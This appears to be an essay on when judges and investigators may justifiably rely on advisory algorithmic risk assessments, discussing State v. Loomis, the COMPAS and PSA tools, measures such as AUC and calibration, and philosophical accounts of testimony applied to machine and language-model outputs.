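# When Judges and Investigators Are Justified in Relying on Algorithmic Advice

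## What is an advisory risk assessment?

An advisory risk assessment is an estimate of how likely a person is to miss a court date, be arrested again or cause some other harm. An official receives it before making a decision and is free to reject it. In the United States, judges see these estimates when deciding on pretrial release and sentences, and parole boards see them too. The estimate is usually a risk score, a number or band that represents how often people with similar recorded traits had the outcome. Officials can seldom check a score themselves, so they need to know when they are justified in acting on one.

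### State v. Loomis

The best-known dispute over such a score is *State of Wisconsin v. Eric L. Loomis*, which the Supreme Court of Wisconsin decided in 2016. Prosecutors in La Crosse had charged Loomis with five offenses, alleging that he drove the car in a drive-by shooting. He denied any part in the shooting but pleaded guilty to two of the lesser charges, attempting to flee a traffic officer and operating a vehicle without its owner's consent. Prosecutors dropped the other three charges but had them "read in", which in Wisconsin lets the judge consider them at sentencing.

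The judge ordered a presentence report, which included a COMPAS assessment. COMPAS (Correctional Offender Management Profiling for Alternative Sanctions) is a commercial product of Northpointe, which now trades as equivant. Its risk report draws on the defendant's criminal file and an interview, and shows three bars, each on a scale of one to ten, for pretrial, general and violent recidivism. Loomis scored high on all three. The presentence report contained a warning that risk scores should not determine whether an offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, but the prosecutor still cited the scores as sentencing factors. In ruling out probation, the judge mentioned the seriousness of the crime, Loomis's history, his record on supervision and the risk assessment. He imposed consecutive terms totaling six years in prison and five years of supervision afterward, against a maximum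 of seventeen and a half years.

Loomis asked for a new sentencing hearing on due process grounds. He argued that he could not test whether the information before the judge was accurate, because Northpointe treats its formula as a trade secret. He also argued that the score describes a group, so a sentence that takes account of it is not individualized. His third argument was that the formula takes sex into account, which a sentencing judge may not do.

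The Supreme Court of Wisconsin rejected all three arguments. On accuracy, it pointed out that Loomis had the same copy of the report as the judge, with a list of 21 questions and answers about his record, and could have disputed any wrong answers, though he could not see how Northpointe weighed them. On individual sentencing, it agreed that a score would raise a due process problem if it were the determinative factor, because COMPAS identifies high-risk groups, not high-risk individuals. Someone who has never committed a violent offense can score medium or high for violence because they are young and unemployed, were first arrested at an early age, and have failed on supervision before. But the court thought that a judge who weighs the score with everything else has more information about the defendant than a judge without it. On sex, the court reasoned that a tool that ignored the difference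 between men's and women's rates of reoffending would misclassify both, and that Loomis had not shown that the judge relied on his being a man.

A Wisconsin judge may therefore consider a COMPAS score, within limits. The score must not determine whether the offender goes to prison or how severe the sentence is, and it must not be the deciding factor in whether the offender can live safely under supervision in the community. The judge must also name other factors that independently support the sentence. Every presentence report with a COMPAS score must carry written warnings: that Northpointe keeps the formula secret, that scores identify high-risk groups rather than individuals, that some studies question whether the tool disproportionately rates minority offenders as high risk, that nobody had yet validated it on a Wisconsin population, and that its makers intended it for corrections staff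 and not for sentencing. These limits are hard to apply. Loomis's judge was choosing between probation and prison, so finding that he could not be supervised safely in the community was very nearly a decision to imprison him.

The court upheld the sentence because the judge had said at a later hearing that he would have imposed the same one without the score. It concluded that he had given the score "little or no weight". Brookings' *Algorithms and sentencing* sees a paradox here. If a secret score is acceptable only where the sentence would have been the same without it, the score is pointless, and if it can change the sentence, the due process question returns. The paradox is slightly weaker than that, because the other factors in a case often support more than one outcome, such as prison or a suspended term, and a low score could lead a judge to choose the milder one even though the other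 factors are enough to support it. Still, the court's only evidence of how much the score mattered was a transcript in which it was one item in a list, and the judge's own word, given after Loomis had challenged the sentence. In June 2017 the United States Supreme Court declined to hear the case.

At oral argument, the Wisconsin justices asked both sides how COMPAS works. Justice Shirley Abrahamson complained in a separate opinion that they got few answers. The court also refused, over her dissent, to accept a brief from Northpointe.

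### From a record to a recommendation

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA) is easier to follow because its developers publish the whole formula. The Laura and John Arnold Foundation created it in 2013 for decisions about release before trial. According to *Criminal Justice Data Used to Develop the Public Safety Assessment*, the researchers began with 1,515,051 cases and 960 possible risk factors. They narrowed the cases to the 746,525 in which the defendant had been released at some point, because a defendant held in jail until trial has no chance to miss a court date or be arrested for a new offense while free. They kept the nine factors that predicted best.

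The nine factors cover age, the current charge and the criminal record. Staff answer a question about each, and every answer earns points toward one or more of three outcomes: failure to appear in court, a new arrest, and a new arrest for a violent offense. Suppose police arrest a man of 21 for a nonviolent offense. He already has a charge pending, one old misdemeanor conviction, and one missed court date in the past two years. Under the point tables in Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Public Safety Assessment* (2020), the work of a national initiative that supports the tool's users, his points are these:

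| Factor | Answer | Failure to appear | New arrest | New violent arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Age at arrest | 21 | – | 2 | – |
| Current violent offense | No | – | – | 0 |
| Pending charge | Yes | 1 | 3 | 1 |
| Any prior conviction | Yes | 1 | – | 1 |
| Prior misdemeanor conviction | Yes | – | 1 | – |
| Prior felony conviction | No | – | 0 | – |
| Prior violent conviction | No | – | 0 | 0 |
| Missed court date, past two years | One | 2 | 1 | – |
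| Missed court date, older | No | 0 | – | – |
| Prior sentence to incarceration | No | – | 0 | – |
| **Total points** | | 4 | 7 | 2 |
| **Result** | | 4 out of 6 | 5 out of 6 | No violence flag |

To turn a score into a probability, someone has to find out how often released people with that score appeared in court and avoided arrest. The grid that officials use in Tuolumne County, California (2024), lists a 73 percent chance of appearing for people with this man's first score and a 55 percent chance of avoiding arrest for people with his second. The county took both figures from the places where the developers built and tested the PSA, and it plans to replace them when it has its own data.

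The grid then converts the two scores into a release level. This man is placed at Level 3, which means court reminders, a monthly check of his criminal record, a monthly check-in, and any other conditions the judge orders. If he had been 23 with the same record, he would have had two fewer points, scored a 4 for new arrest, and been placed at Level 2, which has no check-ins. Any system of bands has cutoffs where a small difference in points changes the result. Bands also hide differences, since a person with 9 points toward a new arrest and a person with 13 both score a 6.

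Finally, the judge considers information that the formula leaves out. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Guide to the Release Conditions Matrix* gives the example of a defendant with no criminal history and a first-degree violent charge, who will score very low. The judge can also hear from the lawyers, the victim and witnesses, and can ask whether the defendant has a job and somewhere to live.

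COMPAS works the same way, but less of the process is visible. Like many tools, it adds a questionnaire about work, schooling and family to the court records, as the news site The Appeal explains. Researchers writing in *Science Advances* in 2018 said it used 137 inputs. The company replied, in equivant's *Official Response to Science Advances*, that the great majority of these assess a person's needs and play no part in the risk score. The one-to-ten score is a rank against a comparison group, not a percentage. On the scale for failure to appear, Northpointe's *Measurement and Treatment Implications of COMPAS Core Scales* (2009) sets low risk at 1 to 4, medium at 5 to 7 and high at 8 to 10. Follow-up is needed to learn what a band means in practice. New York State's Division of Criminal Justice Services (DCJS) followed people on probation there and found that 16.9 percent of those in the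 low band and 53.8 percent of those in the high band were rearrested, so nearly half of the high band had no new arrest during the study.

In *Man and Machine*, a review of the research on judges and risk tools, Dyevre and Shahvaroughi (2026) conclude that most tools in use are old-fashioned statistical formulas. The PSA's points appear to be the rounded results of a logistic regression, a standard method for estimating how each factor shifts the odds of an outcome. Attempts to reconstruct COMPAS suggest that it too is close to a weighted sum. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi could identify only one working example of more advanced machine learning, a system at Pennsylvania's parole board.

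The outcome that a score predicts matters as much as the formula. The Movement Alliance Project found that 68 percent of the 267 jurisdictions it counted used a pretrial tool that predicts missed court dates and new arrests with a single score. A judge who sees only that score cannot tell which of the two to worry about, and each calls for a different remedy. Research summarized by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research shows that reminders by letter, phone or text can raise court appearance rates by roughly 30 to 50 percent. Studies of pretrial monitoring, however, have not found that it reduces arrests.

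### Errors, ranking and calibration

An invented example illustrates most of the statistical terms that recur in arguments about these tools. Suppose a court releases 1,000 people, and police rearrest 200 of them before trial. The base rate, the share of the whole group who have the outcome, is 20 percent. A tool labels 300 of the 1,000 people high risk, and 120 of those 300 are rearrested. The other 180 are false positives, people labeled high risk who are not rearrested. The 80 people rearrested without the label are false negatives. Most people with the label are not rearrested, but the label is still informative because their rearrest rate is 40 percent, twice the base rate.

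The share of correct predictions is a poor measure of such a tool. This one classifies 740 people correctly, but a useless rule that called everyone low risk would get 800 right.

The statistics also don't determine where "high risk" should begin. If the designers lowered the threshold so that 500 people got the label, they might catch 160 of the 200 instead of 120, but with 340 false positives instead of 180. Whether predicting 40 more arrests justifies wrongly labeling 160 more people is a moral and political question, and Dyevre and Shahvaroughi rightly treat the choice of threshold as normative.

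Researchers use the AUC, short for "area under the curve", to compare tools without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen person who has the outcome scored higher than a randomly chosen person who does not. Suppose two people who were rearrested had scores of 5 and 3, and three who were not had scores of 4, 2 and 1. There are six ways to pair someone who was rearrested with someone who was not. The rearrested person has the higher score in every pair except 3 and 4, so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Random scores would give about 0.5, and a perfect ranking would give 1. DCJS reported an AUC of 0.71 for the COMPAS recidivism scale.

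The AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so a tool can rank people well and still give the wrong percentages. Calibration is the match between predicted probabilities and observed frequencies. If a well-calibrated tool gives 100 people a 30 percent chance of rearrest, about 30 of them will be rearrested. If only 15 are, the tool has overstated the risk by a factor of two. The percentages on Tuolumne County's grid are borrowed. People there with higher scores very probably do fail more often, but the county needs local data to check whether 55 percent is the right figure for a score of 5.

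### Advice, presumption and rule

A risk assessment is advisory if the official may reject its output. It is presumptive if the output is the default and the official needs a reason to depart from it. It is determinative if the output settles the decision, either because a rule requires officials to follow it or because in practice they always do. The same formula can be advisory in one courtroom and determinative in another.

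The PSA has changed position on this scale. In the first places to adopt it, a "Decision Making Framework" matched each combination of scores and charges with a recommended decision. In 2018 its owners replaced the framework with the grid of release levels, which applies only after a judge has decided to release someone. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* asks courts to keep recommendations of detention and money bail out of the grid. It also advises against coloring the higher-risk boxes orange or red, on the ground that most people succeed on release and the colors cause needless worry. A PSA score is therefore only information for the judge deciding whether to release someone, but the level of conditions the grid assigns after that decision is presumptive. The developers want exceptions kept to a limited set of situations because they worry that exceptions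 will otherwise overshadow the rule.

A tool's formal status can also differ from its role in practice. A law that requires judges to look at a score, as Kentucky's did by the time of *Loomis*, does not require them to follow it. Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with a tool such as COMPAS in about one case in ten. If staff never recorded an override (a decision that departs from the tool's recommendation), however, COMPAS would be determinative in that department regardless of the manual's wording.

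### Reliance and trust

Chief Justice Patience Roggensack agreed with the result in *Loomis* but wrote separately because her colleagues had used "consider" and "rely" interchangeably. Citing a dictionary, she argued that relying on something means depending on it or placing full confidence in it, while considering it means observing and weighing it. She read the decision as allowing judges to consider COMPAS but holding that they violate due process if they rely on it for the sentence.

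Her worry is sound, but her definition leaves us with no word for the ordinary case, in which a judge gives a score some weight. If a high score moves a judge even slightly toward a stricter decision, the judge has acted on the assumption that the score is at least roughly right, and that assumption needs grounds, just as full confidence would. It is more useful to define reliance as acting or forming a belief on the assumption that a source is right, and to allow that it comes in degrees.

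Trust involves more than reliance. A judge who trusts a probation officer assumes that the officer's report is right and also expects the officer to answer for it, so an invented report would be a betrayal as well as a mistake. A bathroom scale that reads five pounds heavy is inaccurate, but it hasn't betrayed anyone. Judges can clearly rely on COMPAS, but it is much less obvious whether they can trust it, or can only trust the people who designed it and the staff who entered the answers.

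How much officials rely on scores is an empirical question, separate from how much they should. Reliance is warranted when the decision-maker has adequate grounds for it, whether or not the output proves correct. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the Public Safety Assessment* (2022) restricts the PSA to adults who have been booked into jail on a charge and whose cases are pending. A judge who used it to choose a sentence for a convicted man would lack adequate grounds, even if the man went on to do what the score predicted. On the figures that Tuolumne County uses, 9% of people with the lowest score for new arrest will still be arrested. A judge who releases one of them may nevertheless have relied on the score properly.

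### Other kinds of advice

Risk scores are one of several kinds of output that officials are free to reject. Face recognition software compares a photograph, often a still from a security camera, with a database and lists candidates in order of similarity. An investigator then decides whether any of them is the suspect. Police also use risk ratings, for example of how likely a victim is to suffer further violence, when they decide whom to protect and how closely. Courts have begun to receive text from large language models, which generate prose in response to a request, in tasks such as summarizing documents. An analyst can check a risk score by counting how many people in a score band were later arrested, but a summary of a case file has no such frequency to check and reads much like a clerk's writing.

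## Is an algorithm's output testimony?

A judge who doubts a clerk's summary can ask her how she arrived at it. If she only skimmed the file, the judge can blame her, which gives her a reason to read more carefully next time. A judge can't question or blame a bathroom scale, only test it on a known weight or ask another person about it. Philosophers distinguish testimony, in which someone tells another person that something is so, from instrument-based belief, which a person forms by reading a device. The classification affects what a judge should find out before relying on a risk score. If the score is testimony, it makes sense to ask whether its source is honest, competent and ready to defend the claim, whereas if it is an instrument reading, the judge needs to know how well the instrument's past readings matched the facts.

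### Reading a score like a gauge

Goldberg (2012), in *Epistemic extendedness, testimony, and the epistemology of instrument-based belief*, argues that we depend on speakers in a way we do not depend on mechanisms such as clocks. He thinks that when we believe what someone tells us, part of the process that produced our belief took place in the speaker's head. Gerken, in *Critical Study of Goldberg's Relying on Others*, calls this the extendedness hypothesis, according to which the reliability of a hearer's belief depends partly on the thinking that went into the testimony. If a probation officer confuses the defendant with another man of the same name and tells the judge that the defendant once absconded, the judge's belief is badly formed because the officer's was, even though the judge has done nothing wrong.

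A clock doesn't reason, so on Goldberg's view a belief about the time is only as good as the reader's own reasons for relying on that clock. Freiman and Miller (2020), in *Can Artificial Entities Assert?*, quote a later passage in which he writes that reliance on a thermometer is "only as epistemically good as your own grounds for so relying". Those grounds might be its track record or its manufacturer's reputation. The same seems true of relying on a COMPAS score. The New York follow-up study would give a judge there a reason to give weight to a high score, which the score alone would not.

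A gauge that is wrong can still be useful if its error is regular. In *Taking It Not at Face Value*, Iizuka (2024) describes keeping a clock ten minutes fast so that he won't be late. When it shows 1:55, he knows that it is about 1:45. He concludes that an instrument needs stability, meaning a constant relation between its output and the world, and that the reader needs a reliable way to turn the output into a belief. A risk score of 8 out of 10 is neither true nor false until someone interprets it. A tool that reports double everyone's actual risk is therefore still informative to a judge who knows about the doubling, but it badly misleads one who doesn't. If the size of the error varied from county to county and nobody had measured it, no judge could correct for it.

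Ernest Sosa, another philosopher whom Freiman and Miller discuss, goes further than Goldberg and treats human testimony as a kind of instrument. We learn from it, on his view, because it is regularly right. Freiman and Miller object that instruments are reliable because people design, calibrate and maintain them, not by nature, and that we can judge those people as careful or careless. They cite Hasok Chang's history of the thermometer. Early thermometers that agreed at the freezing and boiling points of water gave different readings in the same lukewarm bath, and scientists spent generations adjusting them against one another.

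This is also a difficulty for Goldberg, who now accepts that the norms instrument makers follow give users legitimate expectations. He still sees a difference, because the maker of a thermometer vouches for thermometers of that type but not for the reading of 38.2°C when Sam takes his daughter's temperature. Freiman and Miller reply that human speakers sometimes don't vouch for the particular statement either. In their example, a constable on patrol asks after his wife Betty, and the question passes through a paperboy and two neighbors to her apartment. "She's fine" comes back along the same chain, and the people who pass it on vouch only for repeating it correctly. The example is good, but Betty, at the far end of the chain, knows how she feels and vouches for her answer. A COMPAS score has nobody in her position. Staff entered Eric Loomis's answers and Northpointe chose the weights, but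 no one at the start of the process judged that Loomis was a high risk.

### Outputs in words

An algorithm's output is harder to treat as a gauge reading when it is a sentence rather than a number. Freiman and Miller report that Christopher Green holds that machine testimony simply is testimony. He sees no reason to put two beliefs in different categories if they have the same content and standing, come from the same ability to understand language, and feel the same to the person who forms them. A passenger who hears over an airport loudspeaker that a flight is boarding at gate 12 learns the same thing in the same way whether an employee or a computer makes the announcement. But the two cases differ if the gate is wrong, because the passenger can ask the employee where she got the information and resent her for guessing.

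Bernard Williams thought that machines cannot make assertions because they cannot lie. A machine prints a falsehood only when it has broken down, whereas a person may choose to say something false. Philip Nickel replied that a machine's speech can be insincere if its designers deliberately make it depart from the truth. Freiman and Miller learned from an engineer that some call centers do this. The recorded voice that tells a caller she is third in line may be giving a number that the designers picked to stop her from hanging up, but in that case the designers are the ones lying.

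Freiman and Miller think requiring a capacity for insincerity is too strict, since it would exclude the airport computer. They propose calling an output quasi-testimony if it is in language, if designers built the machine to produce it in a form that users experience as sufficiently like testimony, and if it conforms to a norm close to the one that would govern a human speaker in the same setting. The date stamp on a photograph counts because we read it as a statement of when someone took the picture, but a brain scan or a measurement that needs interpreting does not. The three bars of a COMPAS report probably don't count, since a reader has to know which group the ranking refers to, but the words "high risk" come closer. A judge can easily see whether an output resembles testimony, but not whether it meets the right norm, which the judge most needs to know.

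The prefix "quasi" stands for four differences between machines and people. Two of them, that machines could not joke and could not leave their script, were true of the technology of 2020 but are not true of large language models. Machines still have no moral worth, and they still make mistakes that a person would notice, as when a computer charged a driver's card $81 billion for a tank of gas. A mistyped date of birth in a risk assessment is more dangerous, because the wrong score looks as plausible as the right one.

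Freiman then proposed that beliefs acquired from talking machines form a class of their own, which he called technology-based beliefs. They resemble testimony because their content comes in sentences, and they resemble instrument readings because their source is not human. Iizuka objects that this is only a rough sketch, with no conditions for when such a belief is justified. Freiman (2024), in *AI-Testimony, Conversational AIs, and Our Anthropocentric Theory of Testimony*, offers a more exact notion. The standard theory, he argues, assumes that a testifier has intentions, is open to assessment as a rational and responsible agent, and can be an object of trust. He agrees that machines meet none of these requirements. AI-testimony has three conditions of its own:

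- The output states a proposition, or a listener can infer one from it.
- An AI generated the output, and an algorithm delivered it with no other human directly involved.
- The listener experiences it much as they would experience the same testimony from a person.

If the proposition is also true, Freiman says, the listener gains knowledge by AI-testimony. This definition of knowledge is too broad, because a chatbot that made up a defendant's record and happened to get it right would meet every condition, even though a judge who believed it would be right only by luck. The definition also excludes most of the tools that courts use, although it fits a chatbot that a judge consults directly. A probation officer enters the answers for a COMPAS assessment and attaches the result to a report, and anyone can add up the points of the Public Safety Assessment by hand.

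Mallory (2023), in *Fictionalism about Chatbots*, denies that chatbots produce meaningful speech. On widely held theories, words have meaning because the speaker intends to communicate, follows a convention they could have broken, or stands in the right causal relation to the things the words refer to. Mallory argues that current chatbots do none of this, although people plainly learn things from them. He proposes that users engage in make-believe, treating the text as a prop and imagining that a character is speaking. People often use make-believe to learn about the real world. For example, someone who learns that Crotone lies on the arch of the Italian boot has learned where a real town is. People can learn in this way from a pocket calculator, but not from a Ouija board, because the calculator's outputs correspond systematically to correct sums.

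The fiction adds little to our understanding of a risk score. Northpointe's manual defines what an 8 means, just as a thermometer's maker defined what the marks on the glass mean, and a judge can look it up without imagining anyone speaking. The account is more plausible for generated prose, where it usefully directs the reader's attention to how the prop was made. But Mallory admits that some users really do believe they are dealing with a person. A judge may therefore start by reading a machine's summary as if a clerk had written it, and end up giving it the confidence that only a clerk's reading of the file would deserve.

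### Can a judge trust a machine?

The contrast between trust and mere reliance owes much to Annette Baier. Karen Jones developed Baier's account and concluded that we cannot adopt an attitude of trust toward machinery, however well it works. Álvarez and Espinosa (2024), in *El valor de las creencias testimoniales ante los quasi-testimonios*, defend the same position using Paul Faulkner's distinction between predictive and affective trust. In predictive trust, I depend on you to do something and expect that you will. In affective trust, I also expect you to be moved by my dependence on you. A judge can expect this of a probation officer, who may check her report twice because she knows a man's liberty may depend on it, but not of COMPAS, which applies the same weights whether or not anyone reads the result.

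Álvarez and Espinosa add that testimony is a social practice in which people can be penalized for getting things wrong. A doctor who misses a common disease deserves reproach and may lose her reputation, but no one reproaches a speedometer for a wrong reading. They therefore reject quasi-testimony as a theoretical category for the output of generative AI, although they accept that audiences may treat it as testimony.

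Freiman and Miller defend an attitude they call quasi-trust. They point out that we don't just predict that a speedometer will be right but also think it ought to be. But when it is wrong we complain to the dealer, so we direct the expectation at people even when its immediate object is a device. Freiman accepts this in a later article, where he holds that talk of trusting or assessing such machines should be reduced to talk about the people and institutions behind them. A judge can rely on COMPAS, but it is Northpointe, the company behind it, that the judge can trust or distrust. If Northpointe learned that one of its scales greatly overstated the risk of violence and kept selling it, the company would have betrayed the courts that trusted it.

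### The testimony gap

Sparrow and Flenady (2025), in *The Testimony Gap*, draw a more demanding conclusion from the fact that machines cannot answer for what they do. Their argument has four steps:

1. To assert something is to do something, and whoever does it is answerable for it.
2. Machines are not answerable for anything they do.
3. So machines do not assert, and their outputs are not testimony.
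4. So a machine's output gives nobody a reason to believe or do anything unless a human being vouches for it.

The first step comes from the philosopher Robert Brandom, who holds that asserting a claim means committing oneself to defend it and to accept what follows from it. Someone who says a coin is made wholly of copper ought to agree that it conducts electricity and deny that it is made wholly of aluminum. Some consequences are practical. A two-year-old who says the house is on fire but makes no move to leave has not grasped what the words commit a speaker to. Because asserting is something people do, others can criticize them for doing it badly and, in cases of professional malpractice, punish them.

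Most writers on the ethics of AI accept the second step, that machines are not responsible. Sparrow and Flenady argue that we can hold something responsible only if it makes sense to imagine it feeling remorse or suffering punishment, and that we cannot tell real remorse from a show of it in a thing that looks like a filing cabinet. They recognize that this is controversial, but the argument requires only that machines are not responsible, whatever the reason. Readers who worry about a responsibility gap, where no one may be fairly answerable for a harm done through a machine, already accept this. If they also accept Brandom's account of assertion, they should accept that there is a testimony gap too.

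According to Sparrow and Flenady, people seldom notice the gap between a machine's output and testimony because somebody has usually vouched for the machine before they use it. They think they are relying on the device when they are relying on a designer, a manufacturer or a regulator. When someone vouches for an output, it becomes a claim they are prepared to defend, and other people may then be justified in using it.

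The fourth step is the weak point. Brandom himself discusses a parrot trained to squawk "That is red!" whenever it sees something red. The parrot asserts nothing, because it does not know that red things are colored or that they are not green. But Brandom grants that a listener who knows about the training can infer from the squawk that something red is nearby, since the two are reliably correlated, as light is with a photocell's response. The listener has a reason for belief even though nobody has vouched for the parrot. Smoke is evidence of fire for the same reason. Sparrow and Flenady treat outputs as "evidentially worthless" unless a human vouches for them, but the parrot example shows that a known correlation can also make an output evidence. They nearly concede this when they allow that a person may watch a machine's outputs over time, conclude that the outputs track something, and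 form beliefs on that basis.

The link between a high score and a higher rate of rearrest therefore does not depend on anyone vouching for the score. But while the listener in Brandom's example knows how the parrot behaves, a judge reading a COMPAS report has usually not followed several hundred people with the same score to see whether they were rearrested. The judge learns about the correlation from someone who has, and so relies on ordinary human testimony about the score, even though the score itself is not testimony.

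Vouching also gives the judge someone to question. A correlation holds for a particular population, period and outcome, and the person who vouches for the tool can explain whether the present case falls within those limits. Expecting such questions gives that person a motive to check beforehand. If a claim turns out to be false, they can withdraw it and warn others who relied on it.

Sparrow and Flenady borrow from John McDowell a distinction between justifying a claim and exculpating oneself for having made it. If a person who has vouched for an output is challenged and replies only "the machine said so", the reply may excuse the speaker, but it does not support the claim. To support it, the speaker has to give reasons for thinking the machine reliable. These need not always include a complete explanation of how it works. It can be enough that a person with a record of sound judgment has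 observed the machine to be reliable over time. Sparrow and Flenady also expect the person to have a suitable place in a network of relationships, such as a profession, where others can contest the claim. Even an expert's assurance that a predictive system is reliable does not settle, for example, whether police should use it to justify arrests in a community that they have long over-policed.

### Who vouches for a COMPAS score?

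If a COMPAS score is testimony, its developer, Northpointe, is the obvious candidate for the testifier, since only Northpointe knows the formula. Northpointe can vouch that the software adds up the answers as designed and that a score of 8 ranks a defendant above a given share of the comparison group. But the warnings that Wisconsin requires on every report state that Northpointe intended COMPAS for corrections staff, not for sentencing, so it did not vouch for the use in sentencing that Loomis challenged. The justices also refused Northpointe's brief, so it did not vouch for the tool before them either.

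A researcher who follows people after their assessment can vouch for how often those with a given score reoffended. This is the most valuable kind of vouching because it concerns the correlation between scores and reoffending, but it covers only the population studied. New York's figures, for example, describe people on probation in New York. At the time of *Loomis*, nobody had validated COMPAS on a Wisconsin population, so nobody could tell a Wisconsin judge how often people there with Loomis's scores reoffended.

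The probation officer who prepares the report can vouch for the answers, and is often the only person available to the court who can. But the officer can no more vouch for the weights than a paperboy can vouch for the news he delivers. An officer who passes on every score without considering it has only relayed a number. However, Wisconsin's Department of Corrections expected its staff to disagree with such a tool occasionally, and an officer who considers overriding a score and decides to let it stand has made a judgment about the defendant.

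That leaves the judge, who is responsible for the sentence. A judge who explains a prison term partly by saying that the defendant is likely to reoffend has asserted that claim and owes reasons for it. If the only reason is the score, and the judge knows nothing of how the tool performs, then "COMPAS rated him high" is an excuse in McDowell's sense. *Loomis* requires judges to name other factors that independently support the sentence, which spares them from having to vouch for the score. The required warnings go further, since they amount to an official list of what no one in the case will vouch for about a COMPAS score.

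Each of these people can answer for one part of the score, but no one could answer the question that mattered most to Loomis, which was whether a high score predicted much in Wisconsin. Sparrow and Flenady warn that in such cases we may hold someone responsible for claims they had no way to check. A trial judge who cannot see the formula and has no local study of its accuracy is close to that position, although a judge can always decline to use the score.

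### A number and a paragraph

Suppose a judge receives two documents about the same man. One shows an 8 on a ten-point scale for general recidivism. The other is a paragraph from a language model, which advises against probation on the grounds that the man has no steady work, has failed on supervision before and plays down his part in the offense.

Iizuka classifies a source by how the reader uses its output, not by what the source is. A reader who takes an output at face value treats the source as a testifier, while one who infers from it something other than what it states treats the source as an instrument. People sometimes treat one another as instruments. In one story, a shoeshine boy told the investor Joseph Kennedy to buy stocks, and Kennedy sold his because he took the advice as a sign that the market was about to fall. Iizuka thinks there can be something dishonest in listening to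 a person this way, because it denies them the respect due to someone who is trying to tell the truth. Current machines are not owed that respect. Users can also ask a machine the same thing many times in slightly different ways and share what they learn about how it tends to respond, which would be rude or impossible with a human witness.

A judge can easily treat the score as an instrument. It contains no claim in words, and a judge who has a validation study can replace "8" with "about half of the people in this band were rearrested". With the paragraph, the judge may be inclined to believe the text as written. It contains reasons, like those a speaker gives when challenged, but no one holds them. If the judge asks the model to defend its advice, it will only produce more text. Goldberg's account fits the score well. Mallory's make-believe and Freiman's AI-testimony better describe how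 people take in the paragraph, though the judge cannot learn from either whether to believe it.

One hope is that a careful reader can sort the true statements in such a text from the false ones. Iizuka works out how much that would help. Let *a* be the share of the machine's statements that are true, and *b* the chance that the reader classifies any given statement correctly. The probability that a statement the reader believes is true is then

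*ab* / (*ab* + (1 − *a*)(1 − *b*)).

If the machine is right 60 percent of the time and the reader's filter correctly accepts or rejects its output 90 percent of the time, about 93 percent of the beliefs that the reader forms will be true. Most of that success is due to the reader, who would still reach 90 percent with a machine that was right only half the time. If the filter worked only 60 percent of the time with the original machine, the figure would fall to 69 percent.

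How well a judge can filter out errors depends on the kind of statement. A judge can check the claim that a man failed on supervision by opening the file, so a model's summary of a record can be useful even if it contains errors, provided the judge does open the file. The judge has no comparable way to check the advice that the man is unsuitable for probation. For a risk score, a follow-up study can make up for this by counting what happened to people in the same score band. A recommendation that a model writes afresh for each defendant has no such band, so researchers would have to record many of the model's recommendations and compare them with what happened.

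If a probation officer reads the case file, agrees with a paragraph that an algorithm wrote, and signs it, the paragraph becomes her testimony and the judge can ask her to defend it. If she signs without reading it, the judge can still blame her for errors but has no more reason to believe the paragraph than before.

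## What does a decision-maker need in order to rely on a score?

A probation officer who signs a presentence report gives the judge her word that its contents are true. Philosophers disagree about whether a person's word is enough to justify a belief or whether the hearer also needs separate evidence that the speaker is reliable. Their dispute is about human speakers, but the same question arises for a score. Suppose a judge is about to sentence a man whose report shows an 8 out of 10 for general recidivism, from a tool her county bought from a private company. Either she needs evidence that the tool is accurate before she gives the score any weight, or she may accept the score until she has reason to doubt it.

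### Positive reasons

David Hume argued in his essay on miracles (1748) that we believe witnesses only because experience has taught us that their reports usually match the facts. Philosophers call this view reductionism, because it reduces the authority of testimony to that of perception, memory and inference. The main argument for it is that people lie and make mistakes, so a hearer who believes speakers without grounds for thinking them reliable would believe a bad witness as readily as a good one, and would be right only by luck.

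C. A. J. Coady replied in *Testimony* (1992) that nobody has the experience Hume appeals to. One person can check only a tiny share of what others say. Humanity has collectively checked far more, but each of us knows that only from testimony, so Hume's argument is circular. Elizabeth Fricker's version of reductionism, in *Against Gullibility* (1994), avoids much of this difficulty. It requires a hearer to have grounds for thinking that this speaker is sincere and competent on this subject, but not to show that testimony in general is reliable. The hearer can draw on everything she already knows, including what she learned from other people.

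On this view, the judge needs a reason to think that people who score 8 are rearrested more often than people with lower scores, in a population like this man's. She can't watch a score for hesitation or evasiveness, as Fricker's hearer can watch a speaker, so she needs information from outside the report, such as a follow-up study. Coady's objection has little force here because, although no one can check testimony in general, a county can follow a few thousand people for two years and count the arrests. The judge will still learn the result from the researchers, so she also needs some reason to believe them, such as their independence from the company.

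### A default entitlement

Thomas Reid (1764) thought that people have a natural tendency to tell the truth and a matching tendency to believe what they hear. A child would learn nothing without the tendency to believe, because it has to believe its parents long before it can assess them. In *Content Preservation* (1993), Tyler Burge gave a more general argument for this position, which philosophers call anti-reductionism. An intelligible message normally comes from a rational source, and reason is generally a guide to truth, so a hearer is entitled to accept what she understands, even without evidence about the speaker, unless she has stronger reasons not to. Information that removes or weakens her justification is called a defeater.

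Fricker objects that this permits gullibility. It also seems to reward ignorance, since someone who knows nothing about a source knows of no reason to distrust it.

An anti-reductionist would let the judge accept the officer's statement that the man has two earlier convictions without investigating the officer. It is less clear that she may accept the score of 8 in the same way. In *The Turk Is Mechanical, and Yet He Plays*, Bell (2026) recommends reasoning about AI systems as if they were human testifiers, much as scientists reason from models, while keeping track of how AI systems differ from people. On that approach, the judge may accept a purchased tool's score without investigating the tool only if it has the features that the arguments for trusting human testimony by default depend on.

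The reasons for trusting what people tell us mostly don't extend to a tool. A tool has no natural tendency to tell the truth, and the company behind it has a financial interest in selling it. Burge's argument is easier to adapt, because rational people designed the tool, but none of them formed a view of the man being assessed, as a psychologist would. Also, people who deal with one another every day soon find out who is unreliable, but judges rarely get feedback on their decisions, as the law professor Slobogin observes in *Proving the Future in Criminal Cases*, so a bad tool could stay in use for years without the judge noticing.

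A judge is entitled by default to believe what people say about the tool. If the state's court administration tells her that independent researchers have tested it locally, she may accept this unless she has a reason to doubt it. But the warnings that *Loomis* requires on every COMPAS report are defeaters, so even a judge who started with a default entitlement to believe the score would lose that entitlement on reading them. She would then need the positive reasons that reductionists ask for.

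### Assurance

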